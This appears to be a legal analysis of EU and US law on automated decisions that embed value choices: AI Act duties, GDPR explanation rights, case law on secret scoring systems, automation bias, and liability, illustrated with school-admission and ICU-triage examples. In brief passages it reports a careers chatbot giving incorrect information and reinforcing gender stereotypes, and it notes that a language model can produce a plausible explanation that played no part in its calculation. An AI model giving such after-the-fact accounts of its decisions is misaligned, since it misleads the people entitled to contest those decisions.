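Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". The full lottery is feasible and removes the newcomers' disadvantage, but it also does harm by turning away 15 siblings. The Act does not specify how many split families would outweigh a gap of 22 percentage points, so Article 9 does not clearly require the lottery. A provider could set the largest permitted gap at 10 points, which excludes the first rule, or at 25, which allows all three, and could describe either limit as appropriate.

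*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes to interpret these words through established principles of risk regulation, including proportionality, precaution and the British idea that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that last test, a factory owner must keep making a machine safer until the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth. The test suits machines because the cost is mostly money. In school admissions, making the result fairer to one family takes a place from another, so somebody still has to compare the two harms. The proposal would at least require the provider to explain why it did not reduce the risk further.

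The legislature could hardly have set one limit for schools, loans and border control. But leaving the choice to the provider is a problem, because the provider may be a private company selling to a public authority. An authority that wants to keep control of its values should set the limits itself and write them into the contract before testing begins.

### What the deployer must assess

Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private school that takes part in Madrid's publicly funded system would have to do this assessment,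 but an ordinary company that uses AI to screen job applicants would not, even though hiring is on the high-risk list.

The assessment must describe how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it will probably affect, and what specific harm they risk. It must also describe the human oversight and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. For the school allocator, a useful assessment would contain the weights, the name of the body that adopted them, and the results of running last year's applications through the program. The region needs its own figures, because weights that work well in a city where newcomers live in every district may segregate schools in a city where newcomers all live in one district.

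Article 27 does not require the deployer to compare other sets of weights, consult families, or show that the benefits justify the harm. The deployer must send its results, on a questionnaire designed by the EU's AI Office, to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. It does not need that authority's approval to proceed. Since the July amendment, it may copy or refer to parts of the impact assessment that data protection law already requires. This saves work, but a region's data protection assessment may not cover how a points table affects newcomers.

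*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the duty is a minimum. On this view, Spain could require its authorities to examine fundamental rights more rigorously, for instance by consulting families and publishing the weights. Spain has much less room to add duties for providers, because the Act fully harmonises those so that companies can sell the same product across the EU.

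The July amendment also lets deployers process sensitive data to find and correct bias, under the strict conditions that the Act originally set for providers alone. It does not require deployers to do so.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on all the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines a modification as substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in its original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose.

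Whether a deployer that changes a value weight becomes the provider therefore depends largely on what the vendor tested. Suppose the vendor assessed its allocator with 5 to 20 points for low income. A region that raises the figure from 12 to 20 remains a deployer. A region that chooses 28, which is outside the tested range but still below Spain's 30% cap, becomes the provider if the change affects compliance, for example by creating a new disadvantage for some group, even though Spanish education law treats the two decisions alike. A region would be wise to ask the vendor to test a wide range when it buys the program, although the vendor will want to test a narrow one.

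The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must hand over documentation, disclose known weaknesses and give the technical access needed for testing. It has none of these duties if it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A school that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants could become the provider of a high-risk system and would then have to document how the model weighs siblings against income. The chatbot's developer would not have to help if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

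### Standards and the people who write them

Providers can get some certainty by following harmonised standards. The Commission requests these from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose expert committees draft them. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. If a standard set out how to judge residual risk in school admissions, nearly every provider would use it, because they would have to justify any other method themselves.

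Critics object that technical committees would then decide questions of value. National standards bodies vote, and many of the experts work for companies that can afford to send them. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part, but they have fewer people and no vote. The public has often had to buy the finished text, though the Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law.

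Defenders reply that the standards are voluntary, that the Commission checks each one before citing it in the Official Journal, and that member states and the European Parliament can object. The Commission can also write common specifications if the standards are missing or inadequate. Defenders add that a good standard mostly prescribes a procedure, such as how to test for bias, and leaves the provider to set the limits.

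That last reply answers the objection about committees by giving the decision back to companies. A committee at least has to publish its answer and apply it to everyone, whereas a provider can keep its own limit in a confidential file. Technical committees are well placed to decide how to measure a gap in admission rates, but the authority responsible for the schools should decide how large a gap a public school system may tolerate.

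*AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. Following it gives no presumption of compliance until the Official Journal cites it. The other standards, including those on risk management and data, were still in development.

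### IEEE 7000

IEEE 7000 is an international standard for engineering values into systems. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published it in 2021, and the International Organization for Standardization adopted it the following year. Under the standard, the design team works out who will use the system and whom it will affect, asks these people which values are at stake, and ranks the values. The team then turns the values into requirements that engineers can build and test, and keeps a record that links each requirement to its value.

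This process fills several gaps in the AI Act, which does not require providers to list the values in their systems or find out what the affected people care about. For the school allocator, it would produce a record of who wanted priority for siblings, who objected, and why the priority was kept. The record would not show that the ranking was right, and a team could follow every step and still produce a points table that breaks discrimination law.

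In *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations*, Motnikar, Baum and colleagues (2025) used the standard's concepts to study a careers chatbot that a large European public employment service had launched in early 2024. They selected 187 ethically sensitive conversations, with 593 chatbot outputs, from 16,908 sessions. They identified nine core values and 32 ways the chatbot had violated them. Under truthfulness, for example, they recorded incorrect information. They also report that the chatbot technically avoided discrimination by offering people diverse careers, but subtly reinforced gender stereotypes.

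A general list of principles might well have missed that. But the researchers found these problems in real conversations after the launch, so the study better supports monitoring a system in use than predicting its faults beforehand. Different researchers coded different parts of the data and settled doubts by discussion. They chose not to measure how often they would have agreed, so another team might have found other values. The chatbot would probably not be high-risk under the AI Act, because it gave careers advice and did not select anyone for a job.

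IEEE 7000 has no legal force of its own. It is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it creates no presumption of compliance with the Act. The records it calls for could still supply much of the documentation and risk analysis that the Act requires. A contract can make the standard binding, and a public authority can ask for it when buying software. Liability law determines whether complying with any standard protects a company in a lawsuit.

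### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. Regulation 2026/1744 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the Official Journal, Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and the regulation is dated 8 July, though Marcelin gives 29 May as the adoption date. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

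The legislature postponed the August 2026 deadline because the standards were missing and many member states had not set up the authorities that enforce the Act. Without the standards, companies would have had to guess what counted as adequate testing, and might have had to repeat the work once the standards appeared. This would have been hardest for small companies, which cannot easily pay lawyers and engineers to develop their own methods.

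The argument against the delay is that people are already applying for school places, jobs and loans, and will wait sixteen months longer for protection. Many of the duties can be met without a standard. A provider can write down its weights and the reasons for them today, and a region can work out which families its allocator would disadvantage. The legislature could have kept the original date for the duties to document and assess, and postponed only the parts that depend on technical methods.

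The rules for older systems make the delay longer in practice. A high-risk system already in use on the starting date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If a vendor has lawfully sold a single copy by then, it can keep selling the same model unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A region that installed a learned allocator in November 2027 could therefore use it for almost three school years before the duties applied. Madrid publishes a points table for each school year, and it is unclear whether new weights would count as a significant design change. They probably would not if the weights are ordinary settings, but this is harder to judge if the program has to learn them again.

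Some critics think the EU should have changed the duties as well as the dates. Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only give the EU more time. The delay may still be too short. The Commission had proposed to start the duties once standards and other support were available, with a final deadline in case they never were. The regulation sets fixed dates instead, so providers of listed systems must comply in December 2027 even if the committees are late again.

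## What explanation is owed to the person affected?

A family has no right to see the technical file that the AI Act requires for a school allocator. A parent who wants to know why her child did not get a place has to rely on other rules, the most important of which in Europe is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR covers any software that processes personal data, whether it uses a hand-written points table or a learned model.

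### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

Software may decide alone under three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. A school authority would normally need such a law, because a publicly funded place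 isn't a commercial contract and parents who need a school can't easily refuse consent.

Credit agencies used to argue that Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply to them because they only supplied scores. SCHUFA, the main German agency, gave a rejected loan applicant her score and a rough outline of its method. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would not get an explanation from anyone, since the lender does not know how the agency calculated the score.

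The Court did not set a threshold for "strongly". According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. If a recruiter reads only the top 20 of 500 ranked applications, the ranking has in effect decided the outcome for the other 480. The position is less clear if the recruiter reads all 500 and uses the ranking to break ties.

In Madrid, staff check each family's documents and Raíces allocates the places. A clerk who confirms an address doesn't influence how many points it is worth or who gets in, so the allocation is probably still "solely automated".

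### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case on what this means is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

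An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that CK had not received enough information. The agency gave her nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already complied. The next court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed her own data, the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the agency should also provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check this information.

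The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation". The controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how it used them. CK can't contest a decision that she does not understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient, because neither would help her contest it. The controller must provide an explanation even if the system is complicated.

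The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. An agency can produce one even for a model that nobody understands, by running it again with different inputs. But several changes may each reverse a refusal, and the agency picks which to mention. A borrower who learns that she needed another €200 a month may never find out that a different postcode would also have been enough.

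If the controller believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake, and the CJEU held that EU law does not allow this.

*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer law blog, calls the ruling a first step. In most countries, consumers can already see which data an agency holds, but agencies have refused to disclose how they weight that data. Agencies can also still make a consumer go through an authority first. The CJEU ruled on CK's dispute over a phone contract more than five years after she first won in Austria, and few people would pursue such a case for that long.

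### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation, which also applies when a person makes the final decision.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Any that processes personal data | High-risk AI listed in Annex III, except for critical infrastructure |
| Human role | None that is meaningful, or someone draws strongly on a score | A person may decide on the basis of the output |
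| Effect | Legal or similarly significant | The same, and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who explains | The controller, which may be the company that calculates the score | The deployer |
| What they explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |

Raíces is almost certainly not AI under the Act, so of the two rights to an explanation, only the GDPR's could apply. If the region bought an allocator that learns its weights, and officials seriously reconsidered each result, only Article 86 would apply. If officials seriously reconsidered the results of a hand-written table, neither right would apply, and the family would have to rely on public bodies' ordinary duty to give reasons.

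It is unclear whether the "main elements of the decision" include the weights. It is also doubtful whether anyone can use the Article 86 right to an explanation before December 2027, when the rules that classify listed systems as high-risk start to apply. The exemption for older systems whose design has not changed seems to exclude this right as well.

### Three explanations for applicant A

Applicant A has a sibling at the school and lives nearby. Under the second set of invented weights, which favours low income, she still loses the last place, with 9 points to the other applicant's 12. The school could send her parents any of these explanations.

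| Kind of explanation | Text |
|---|---|
| Formula | Score = 5 × sibling + 4 × proximity + 12 × low income. Places go to the highest scores. |
| Value | The system promotes equality. |
| Facts and weights | Your child got 5 points for a sibling at the school and 4 for living nearby, but none of the 12 points for low income. The total of 9 was too low for a place. The regional education authority set these points. With a low family income, your child would have had 21 points and a place. |

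The formula is much simpler than the ones the CJEU had in mind, and a patient parent could work through it. But the letter would probably fail because it does not show which facts the school used. If a clerk had forgotten to record the sibling, A's parents could not tell from the letter.

The explanation "The system promotes equality" would certainly fail, because it mentions none of A's data and the school could send it to every family, including those whose children got in. It is no more informative than the "equal weighting" that Dun & Bradstreet claimed, and would be just as hard to check.

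The last explanation should satisfy the Court. It goes beyond what the ruling requires by naming the body that set the weights, which matters to parents who want to challenge the table.

This explanation creates a privacy problem. Under these weights, a sibling and a nearby home together earn only 9 points, so a child can score more than that only if the family has a low income. Anyone who knows the weights and which child got the last place can infer that this child's family has a low income, even if the letter never mentions B. The real Madrid table has more criteria, so a total reveals less. In a small school with few applicants, the authority may still have to choose between a full explanation for one family and privacy for another.

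Osman's definition requires a value-aware system to explain its behaviour in terms of values. This is compatible with the GDPR if the explanation follows the taxonomy down from equality to income, and then to the specific fact the school checked and the 12 points it was worth. Mentioning equality is then useful because A's parents can object that the school measures it badly. But the explanation must describe what the program actually did. A language model can write a plausible story about equality for almost any ranking, and a story that played no part in the calculation does not meet the Court's standard.

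### Whether she can demand reasons for the weights

A's parents now know that low income earned 12 points, but not why. The reason matters because A would have won if low income had earned 8.

The GDPR probably does not entitle parents to a justification of the weights. Arguably, the "principles" behind a decision include the policy behind the weights, and parents who don't know the policy cannot contest the decision effectively. But the CJEU described an explanation of how the controller used a person's data, and was willing to accept one that only shows how different data would have changed the result. Neither explanation requires the controller to justify its weights. Article 86 of the AI Act does not clearly go further, since a deployer can state the main elements of a decision without justifying them.

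Administrative law is more helpful against a public authority. Spanish law requires authorities to give reasons for discretionary decisions and to justify new regulations in their preambles, and a court can review whether the weights are lawful. But a preamble is addressed to everyone, and in it the authority may state only that the table promotes equal access, without explaining why the figure is 12. A private lender has no such duty to its customers and normally has to justify a weight only in a discrimination case.

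### What courts did when the logic was secret

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a risk score produced by a secret method. Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence after COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, rated him a high risk. Its maker would not disclose how it weighted the factors. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he could not challenge the score's accuracy. The court replied that he could check his questionnaire answers and the public records behind the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It required future reports to warn judges about the secrecy and other limitations of COMPAS. Such a warning may make a judge more cautious, but it doesn't help a defendant show that the program weighted a factor wrongly.

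A year later, another American court was less tolerant of secret software that Houston's school district had used to score its teachers. The federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go ahead because they could lose their jobs over scores they had no way to verify. The parties then settled.

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to link records from different public bodies and flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It kept the risk model secret, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise adapt to it. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Without the model, the court could not check whether the interference was proportionate, or whether using SyRI in poor neighbourhoods led to discrimination. The government's worry about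 fraudsters was reasonable, but it could have shown the model to the judges in confidence. The court did not decide whether Article 22 of the GDPR applied.

The Spanish Supreme Court went furthest in September 2025, when it ordered the government to release the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, had asked for the code after finding that BOSCO refused the discount to some people who were entitled to it. The government objected that disclosure would infringe intellectual property and endanger security, and the lower courts agreed. The Supreme Court held that these interests did not outweigh the public's right of access to information about a program that decides on social benefits.

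This is consistent with the CJEU's view that an algorithm is not an explanation. CK needed to understand her own refusal, and source code would not have helped her much. Civio wanted to find errors that affect thousands of people, most of whom would never sue. Anyone can use the Spanish right of access, not only people refused by a program, and it applies whether or not the program counts as AI. But it covers only information that public authorities hold, so it places no duty on a private company that scores loan applicants.

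### Whether a human reviewer helps

Under guidelines that the European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. If the reviewer routinely approves what the software suggests, the decision is still solely automated. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took this approach in a 2023 case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the decisions, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

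Experiments suggest that even conscientious reviewers often defer to a computer. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight. Students without a computer aid noticed 97% of the critical events. Those with a usually reliable aid noticed only 59% of the events it failed to report.

Automation bias also affects professionals. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong.

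| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these cases wrong.

Evidence from public administration is more mixed. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. They found no sign that people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from a person or a computer. The researchers found no such pattern in the third experiment, with civil servants, but it took place shortly after the childcare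 benefits scandal, when Dutch officials had good reason to be careful.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that human review caught some errors at a child-protection hotline in the United States. A fault had caused the hotline's system to show staff some wrong risk scores. The staff, who had their own information from the calls and case records, were less likely to follow those scores than the correct ones. The evidence from Poland is less encouraging. Its job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get, and officials changed the result in fewer than one case in a hundred. This does not prove that they deferred too much, since the program may usually have been right, but they also had very little time for each person.

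Reviewers therefore seem most useful when they have information the software lacks and have time to think about it. Asking them to reach their own view before they see the software's output would probably also help. But none of this would get A a place, because the school applied its weights correctly.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The current text gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The new text would instead say that such decisions are allowed only under the existing exceptions, and that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The Commission's stated reason is legal certainty. A bank employee could assess almost any loan application by hand, so on a strict reading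 of "necessary", lenders could hardly ever use the contract exception.

In February, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) issued a joint opinion on the Digital Omnibus proposal. They want to keep the ban in principle, as the CJEU has interpreted it, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. In their press release, EDPB and EDPS (2026) ask for clarification to make the changes "meaningful and legally sound". The digital rights network EDRi warns in its *Assessment of the first draft* that the proposal could make automated decisions easier to justify in contracts.

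The change from a right to a conditional permission may matter less than it seems, because a rule that allows something in only three cases still forbids it in all others. The clause on contracts matters more, because if it is irrelevant that a human could make the decision, a lender may be able to call automation necessary when it is merely cheaper.

The Council, which represents the member states, first dropped the amendment and then brought back a milder version. Its May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), keeps people's "right not to be subject" to automated decisions. The clarification about contracts survives only in Recital 38, which explains the law but is not binding by itself. The recital adds that a controller with several equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one, so it compares automated methods only with one another, not with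 a human decision. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) regrets that the Commission's most useful clarification is no longer in the binding text, and objects that the draft leaves the EDPB to specify the criteria for Article 22 decisions.

A less prominent amendment could affect explanations more directly. The Commission wanted to let controllers refuse access requests from people who abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A's parents want a school place, so a school might have tried to refuse their request on this ground. Cuatrecasas reports that the EDPB and EDPS objected to the reference to other purposes because the GDPR also protects other fundamental rights. The May draft instead requires the controller to demonstrate an "abusive intention", such as making a request only to provoke a refusal and then claim compensation.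 Under that wording, a school should not be able to refuse a request from parents who are preparing an honest appeal.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl, who expected Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Negotiations between the institutions cannot start until Parliament does so (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The February date now looks optimistic, because the Swedish business federation reported on 7 December that Parliament had paused its talks over a split within the centre-right EPP, Parliament's largest group (Svenskt Näringsliv, *Digital Omnibus*). Article 22 remains in force unchanged in the meantime.

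## Who is liable when a value choice causes harm?

Liability law decides who must compensate people for harm. When a value-aware system is involved, much depends on why the harm occurred. The system may have misapplied the values someone chose, or it may have correctly applied an unreasonable choice. Sometimes the choice was reasonable and lawful, but a person still lost because there was not enough of a resource for everyone.

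### One intensive care bed

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive care bed and two patients, Marta and Jon. Marta has a 90% risk of dying without the bed and a 50% chance of surviving with it. Jon has a 20% risk of dying without it and a 90% chance of surviving with it. The hospital's software scores patients on urgency, the risk of dying without the bed, and on prospects, the chance of surviving with it. (All these figures are invented.)

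If urgency and prospects each count for half, Marta scores 70 and Jon 55. This rule is sensible because it ranks patients by how much the bed improves their chances, which is 40 percentage points for Marta and 10 for Jon.

| What happened | Marta's score | Jon's score | Who dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values misapplied: the software misreads a blood test and puts Marta's urgency at 40 | 45 | 55 | Marta |
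| Unreasonable values: urgency counts for 10% and prospects for 90% | 54 | 83 | Marta |
| Lawful values, correctly applied: half and half | 70 | 55 | Jon |

The 10/90 weights are hard to defend. On average 1.3 of the two patients survive if Marta gets the bed, but only 1.0 if Jon does.

| Possible defendant | Misread blood test | 10/90 weights | Jon's death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, for a defective product | Perhaps, if it set the weights | No |
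| Hospital | If it skipped tests or ignored warnings | If it chose the weights or never checked them | No |
| Doctor | If the score was plainly wrong and the doctor followed it | If Marta's condition plainly called for an exception | No |
| Public authority | If it runs the hospital | If it prescribed the weights, though the law often protects such choices | Usually not |

Jon's family has almost no case, because losing out is not enough for a claim. A legislature could set up a fund for such families, as the United States did for people injured by vaccines, but no general fund exists for people who lose under a fair ranking.

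Marta's family has a problem too, even if everyone agrees the software was wrong. Of 100 patients like her, 90 die without the bed, and the bed would save 40 of those 90, or 44%. An English court asks whether she would more likely than not have survived with the bed, so the family would probably get nothing. The House of Lords applied this rule in 1987 to a boy who had lost a 25% chance of recovery because his hospital missed a hip injury. French and Spanish courts can award compensation for the lost chance itself.

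In the United States, nobody can sue the federal government over a policy choice that the law left to its discretion, even if it abused that discretion. If the department that runs the veterans' hospitals prescribed the 10/90 weights, it would probably be immune from suits over that choice, but not over a technician's mistake with the blood test. Spain's Law 40/2015 is worded more generously, since it makes authorities pay for harm that a person has no legal duty to bear. In medical cases, however, Spanish courts generally ask whether the staff met professional standards.

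### Defective products in the EU

Under the EU's strict liability rules, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it was careful. The rules date from 1985, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether they cover software. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), settled the question. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists embedded and stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems among the products the directive covers. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

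A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers, among other things, the design, the foreseeable uses, the effect of any ability to keep learning, and, for a product meant to prevent harm, whether it failed to do so. Software that misreads a blood test is an easy case. The 10/90 weights are harder, because the court must decide how much weight the public is entitled to expect a triage tool to give to urgency. A simulation that shows more deaths under these weights would be strong evidence of a defect, but a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

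The family must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive helps them. Once they make a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which would include the weights, while protecting trade secrets. The court presumes a defect if the developer refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the family may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions, and in Marta's case it would no doubt point to the 44%.

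Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for things used only for work. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not count by themselves. A child who loses a school place or an applicant who loses a job because of a badly chosen weight therefore has no claim under the directive for that loss, although discrimination law or the GDPR may provide one.

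The directive also does not govern the liability of a hospital that only uses a defective product. The CJEU decided this under the old rules in 2011, after a faulty heated mattress burned a boy during an operation in Besançon. French law could therefore make the public hospital pay even if it was not at fault, while other countries could require proof of negligence. But a hospital that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer. If changing the weights to 10/90 altered the risks in a way the developer had not assessed, the hospital would be strictly liable.

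A developer escapes liability if the defect results from obeying a mandatory legal requirement, but following a customer's specification is not a defence. The legal-requirement defence could matter for triage. In 2022, Germany's parliament required hospitals short of intensive care beds in an epidemic to allocate them solely by patients' current, short-term chance of survival. In the example, a tool that scored only that chance would pick Jon. The Constitutional Court annulled the rule in 2025 because the federal parliament had no power to make it. The episode also suggests that judges will be slow to call a weight unreasonable when a parliament has chosen a similar one.

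According to the European Parliament, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for countries to put the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, Marta's family cannot rely on the directive against a private developer. They can ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

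### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a defendant had breached a duty of care, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, because it saw no prospect of agreement.

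The withdrawal matters most for claims against users such as hospitals and employers, and for harm that the product rules exclude. Marta's family would have to sue the hospital under national law, and the rules on proof differ from country to country. The rejected job applicant faces the same problem and also has no injury to show. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses these gaps with Jahangir in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) as part of a renewed push for EU rules on AI liability.

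The strongest argument against a second directive is that the product rules already cover the worst injuries, and that the AI Act had just given companies many new duties. That argument is reasonable for a misread blood test but less convincing for a value choice, because the hospital may have made the choice itself, and the family then needs the hospital's records more than the developer's.

### Negligence and design defects in the United States

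To win a negligence case, a claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that this caused her harm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant who fails to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss.

Suppose the hospital could have tested the 10/90 weights on last year's patients for $30,000, and that the test would have prevented three deaths. At any plausible value of a life, P × L is far larger than B, so skipping the test was negligent. The formula works well here because the precaution costs only money. It helps much less if the hospital has tested two sets of weights that save the same number of patients, but different patients.

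American law also has strict liability for products. For design defects, most states use some form of risk-utility test, which compares a design's dangers with its benefits. Under the American Law Institute's summary of the law, which carries great weight with judges, the claimant must in most cases show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. California law is more favorable to claimants because once they prove that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

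A value weight looks very much like a design. The developer chooses it once for every copy, just as a car maker chooses where to put the fuel tank, and both choices involve the same sort of trade-off. Marta's lawyers could propose equal weights as the alternative design, which would cost almost nothing to adopt and save more patients.

The comparison with a fuel tank fails when saving one patient means losing another, because a stronger tank makes every passenger safer and its only drawback is cost. If one hospital favours patients who have waited longest and another draws lots, neither design is safer overall, and a jury that found either defective would be making health policy. If the developer supplies a slider for setting the weights and the hospital sets it at 10/90, the developer designed only the slider, and its fault, if any, is having allowed that setting without a warning. When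 the model's weights are learned instead, the claim costs more to prove, because the claimant's expert may have to retrain the model to show that a better version was possible.

### Whether a score is a product at all

Before an American court applies the risk-utility test, it has to decide that the software is a product. Courts have traditionally not treated ideas and information as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher strictly liable after readers of its encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants.

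The closest precedent for a value weight is *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020). New Jersey's courts used a points-based risk score to help decide which defendants to release before trial. A man released this way allegedly murdered Christian Rodgers days later, and Rodgers's mother sued the foundation that had developed the score. The federal appeals court held that the score was not a product under New Jersey law because it was neither tangible nor sold commercially. The court added that information, guidance and recommendations are not products. The decision is not binding precedent, and a hospital's triage tool, unlike the score, would be commercial. But the tool, like the score, produces a recommendation from a few weighted factors.

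*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) supports the opposite conclusion. Megan Garcia sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge in Florida let her product claims proceed insofar as they concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed this distinction. Under the judge's approach, Marta's family should argue that the weights in the program are defective and avoid describing the ranking as bad advice.

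Congress could settle the matter. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would define an AI system as a "covered product" under a federal product liability law.

### How far compliance protects a defendant

Breaking a safety rule usually hurts a defendant's case more than following one helps it. In the EU, breach of a mandatory safety requirement can create a presumption that the product was defective, but a developer that follows every harmonised standard can still be held liable. The AI Act's duties for high-risk medical devices start only in August 2028, so claimants cannot use a breach of those duties to trigger the presumption before then, though the separate rules on medical devices already apply.

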